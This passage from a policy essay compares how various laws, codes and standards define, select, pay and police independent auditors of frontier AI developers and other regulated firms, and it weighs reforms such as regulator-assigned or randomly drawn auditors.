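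A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and it can write those standards knowing who will apply them. The White House has also described the auditor's job more broadly than the accord does. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it said the companies will hire auditors "to monitor model safety". The public could easily believe that an auditor is doing this broader job when the auditor's contract covers only the narrower one.

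### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord uses the word "independent" without defining it. Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, complains that it also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, she says, two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that audits safety controls it helped to design, which nothing in the accord rules out. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

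Schellman sells accredited audits of this kind, so stricter entry requirements could bring it business. An auditor of technology companies similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That auditor has a commercial interest too. But anyone can confirm the criticism by reading the accord, and careful firms do have a reason to want rules that penalize carelessness.

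### European rules for general-purpose models

Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and test them adversarially, but may do this themselves. Developers can also sign and follow a July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They are excused from using external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

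Under the code, evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and if the developer does not control their conclusions. This test covers more than fees, and METR's team in Anthropic's offices might not meet it. The code does not specify what share of an evaluator's income from one developer would make it financially dependent.

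The code also bars a developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluator's permission, which should make it harder to learn the secret test tasks and train a later model on them. The developer must send the European Commission's AI Office any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose them or why it used none. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

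The Commission can also take over the choice of evaluator. Under Article 92 of the Act, it may evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The experts must be independent of every AI provider. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access for such an evaluation. This power comes closest to the arrangement in which a regulator appoints the auditor and sets the question, but the Commission needs a reason to use it and does not have to evaluate every model.

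### State laws and two federal proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Legislators removed an earlier clause that would have required independent audits from 2030. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about its own compliance, but the law sets no penalty for evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

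Illinois's SB 315 requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies as the main difference between it and the laws in California and New York. Both leading federal proposals would override state laws of this kind, so the proposals' requirements for auditors matter even in states that have already acted.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance with it, according to Trahan's office (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). BillTrack50 explains that the very largest developers would also need "independent verification organizations" to assess whether the framework adequately reduced catastrophic risks. A biased auditor would have much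 more discretion in that assessment than in the compliance audit.

The bill would require these verification organisations to have a licence. PolicyRisk reports that they would have to show technical qualifications and independence from the AI industry, and could lose the licence if they made a material misrepresentation or stopped being independent. They would assess each of the largest developers at least every six months and see unredacted documents. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. A verifier that took most of its income from AI developers might have trouble showing that it was independent, unless the rules defined independence in a way that made an exception for assessment fees.

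The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain disasters, such as a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

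Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape their developer's control. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

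Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The emissions-testing garages in New York State did become more lenient when they had nearby rivals. By contrast, Policy Gradients argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market that attracts former AI engineers, insurance experts and staff from government safety institutes, each with a track record to protect. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

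A licence would keep out the least competent firms, and the threat of losing it would give the others a reason to be careful. But a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed firm, and a track record protects the public only if someone finds out which reports were wrong. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, from June, would also have shielded verifiers from liability. This might have drawn more firms into a small market, but it would have removed one of the few penalties for careless work.

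Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### ISO/IEC 42006

Standards bodies have more detailed rules about auditors, but for a different kind of audit, which checks how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what that management should include, such as how the organisation assigns responsibility and assesses risks. An organisation can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets this standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these certification bodies, such as what their auditors must know about AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

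The general standard states that a certification body's income comes from the clients it certifies and that this threatens its impartiality. It permits this arrangement but requires the body to identify and manage such threats. The body may not assign anyone to an audit who has advised the client on its management system in the previous two years. An accreditation body checks whether the certification body follows these rules and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation.

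The firm in Desai's example, which audited controls it had recently helped to design, would clearly breach these rules. But a certificate shows only that the developer has a system for managing risks, and a developer could hold one while releasing a model that solves 35 of the 100 hacking tasks. If a company hired an accredited certifier to meet its December deadline, its auditor would meet a real independence standard but might never test a model.

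### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. City rules exclude auditors who have ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, an auditor may not work for the employer or the software company, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

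The procedure leaves little to the auditor's judgment. The main calculation is an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor reports the figure and readers draw their own conclusions, as they do with an accountant's report on agreed-upon procedures.

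This worked poorly, mostly for reasons unrelated to the calculation. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required disclosures at 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether an employer with no published audit was breaking the law, did not use such a tool, or had decided that the law did not apply to it.

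For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and concluded that the city had not established an effective system. Interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, despite the written definition, and auditors had trouble getting data. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

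The city's experience suggests that regulators can focus too much on defining the auditor and the audit steps. The fixed calculation took discretion away from auditors, but employers kept the more important choice of whether to have an audit at all. An AI developer would have a similar choice if it could decide which models, or which internal-only versions, an audit rule covered.

### The EU's audits of large online platforms

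The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed independence rules of any law discussed here. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It also may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. Its report must include a declaration of interests.

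What auditors must assess is much less precise than in New York. They must give an opinion on whether the platform has met its legal duties, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or public health. The Commission's detailed rules call for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann's *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warned that the traditional audit firms were likely to dominate this work and reduce it to their own standard methods. Large accounting and consulting firms did carry out most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024.

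Some of those auditors declined to give an opinion on matters that the Commission was already investigating. This was cautious and perhaps sensible, but it made the audits least informative where regulators had the most serious doubts. The Commission also found breaches by its own means, issuing preliminary findings against X in July 2024, before the first audits were public, and fining the company €120 million in December 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated a sample of the platform audits, so it is unclear whether the detailed independence rules made the audits more accurate.

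### The rules compared

The rules differ on whether a firm could audit a developer's safety controls if it helped design them 18 months ago and gets 30% of its income from the developer, but its audit fee doesn't depend on the result. The White House accord would allow the audit, and it seems Anthropic's draft bill would too. The platform rules, applied by analogy, would allow it because more than 12 months have passed. The ISO rules would bar the people who gave the advice until two years had passed, and New York City's rules would bar the firm permanently. Under the EU code, it would depend on whether 30% counts as financial dependence. All these rules use the word "independent", so a reader who sees it in an audit report has to find out which rules the auditor followed.

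| Rules | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who writes the procedure | Who checks independence | What happens after a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Not specified | Nobody | No stated consequence |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer, in practice | Developer and evaluator, within the code's criteria | Developer explains its choice to the AI Office | The Commission can evaluate the model itself and fine the developer |
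| Commission's own evaluations under the AI Act | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission | The Commission can replace its experts |
| California and New York laws | Developer, if it uses one | Not specified | Developer describes it in its framework | Nobody | Fines for the developer's own false statements |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer, in the market supporters describe | Verifier, within federal rules | Federal licensing authority | The verifier can lose its licence |
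| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, with no federal standards | Evaluator certifies itself | There is no licence to lose |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisation seeking the certificate | The same organisation | Certification body, within the standards | Accreditation body | The certifier can lose its accreditation |
| New York City hiring audits | Employer or software company | Employer or software company | City | Nobody routinely | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation for employers |
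| EU platform audits | Platform | Platform | Auditor, within Commission rules | Auditor declares its interests, and the Commission can review them | The Commission can fine the platform for its own breaches |

Under all of these rules, the company chooses its own auditor, except when the Commission does the evaluation itself. Penalties mostly fall on the company, which is reasonable if it misled the auditor but does little to deter an auditor from misleading everyone else. The FRONTIER Act and the ISO system can penalize auditors, but only if somebody discovers that a report was false. None of these rules requires anything close to the highest of the proposed AI Assurance Levels.

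### Should someone else choose or pay the auditor?

A public body could choose the auditor, pay the auditor from a levy on developers, or do both. The two reforms solve different problems. Suppose there are five licensed auditors, one of whom passes every model. A developer that knows which one and can choose freely can hire that auditor, and the regulator then learns nothing from the pass, even if the fee came from a central fund. If the regulator draws the auditor at random, the chance of a forced pass is one in five, which left a pass with a factor of 3.4 in the earlier calculation.

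Payment still matters when auditors are assigned at random, because an auditor that gets other work from the developer has a reason to please it. The Gujarat trial introduced random assignment and payment reform together, so it does not show that either would work alone.

Proposals to assign auditors have had mixed political success. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board under the SEC assign rating agencies to certain complex bonds, but the final law called for a study first, and the SEC has not adopted the system. Since 2020, South Korea's financial regulator has assigned financial auditors to most listed companies for three years after every six years in which the companies choose their own. Companies have complained about higher fees and about auditors who do not know their business.

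An AI developer would have better grounds for the second complaint. METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic's research, even though the two already had a relationship. An auditor drawn at random every six months would spend much of its time learning how the developer's systems worked. Assigning an auditor for two or three years would reduce the share of time spent learning, but would let some familiarity develop between auditor and developer.

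A shortage of expertise is a bigger obstacle. Suppose eight firms hold licences, but only three can test for biological risks, one of those has advised the developer, and another is busy. Only one firm is then left in the draw. The regulator could widen the pool by admitting less skilled firms, but their weaker tests would pass more unsafe models, which could cancel out the benefit of reducing bias. And if the new firms recruit former AI engineers, as Policy Gradients suggests, some will have old colleagues at the companies they audit or own shares in them.

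Assigning auditors also gives power to the government, which has interests of its own. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the White House accord. Trump has praised the "tremendous self-policing" of the companies that signed it, so a damning audit might embarrass his administration. The government could also assign a harsh auditor to a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. This helps explain why a company that supports audits would want to keep officials from setting standards for auditors, though the draft gives developers the same protection from regulators who are strict but not vindictive.

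A public lottery would prevent officials from picking the auditor for a particular company, but they would still control the list of licensed firms and could drop one they found too strict or too lenient. A licensing board would be harder to misuse if its members served fixed terms and had to give written reasons for every refusal, and auditors could challenge its decisions in court.

The government could also let developers choose the auditor for each assessment, then assign a second auditor to repeat only some of them. If all six signatories of the accord came under the FRONTIER Act's six-month rule, they would need at least 12 assessments a year, and repeating a quarter of them would take three. Three competent teams are much easier to find than 12, and an official who wanted to favour a company would have to contend with the first auditor's recorded findings. Each repeat would also provide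 some evidence about how often auditors chosen by developers wrongly give a pass, which nobody has yet measured for AI. The second auditor would need the same unredacted documents and the same version of the model as the first, so the law would have to make developers keep both.
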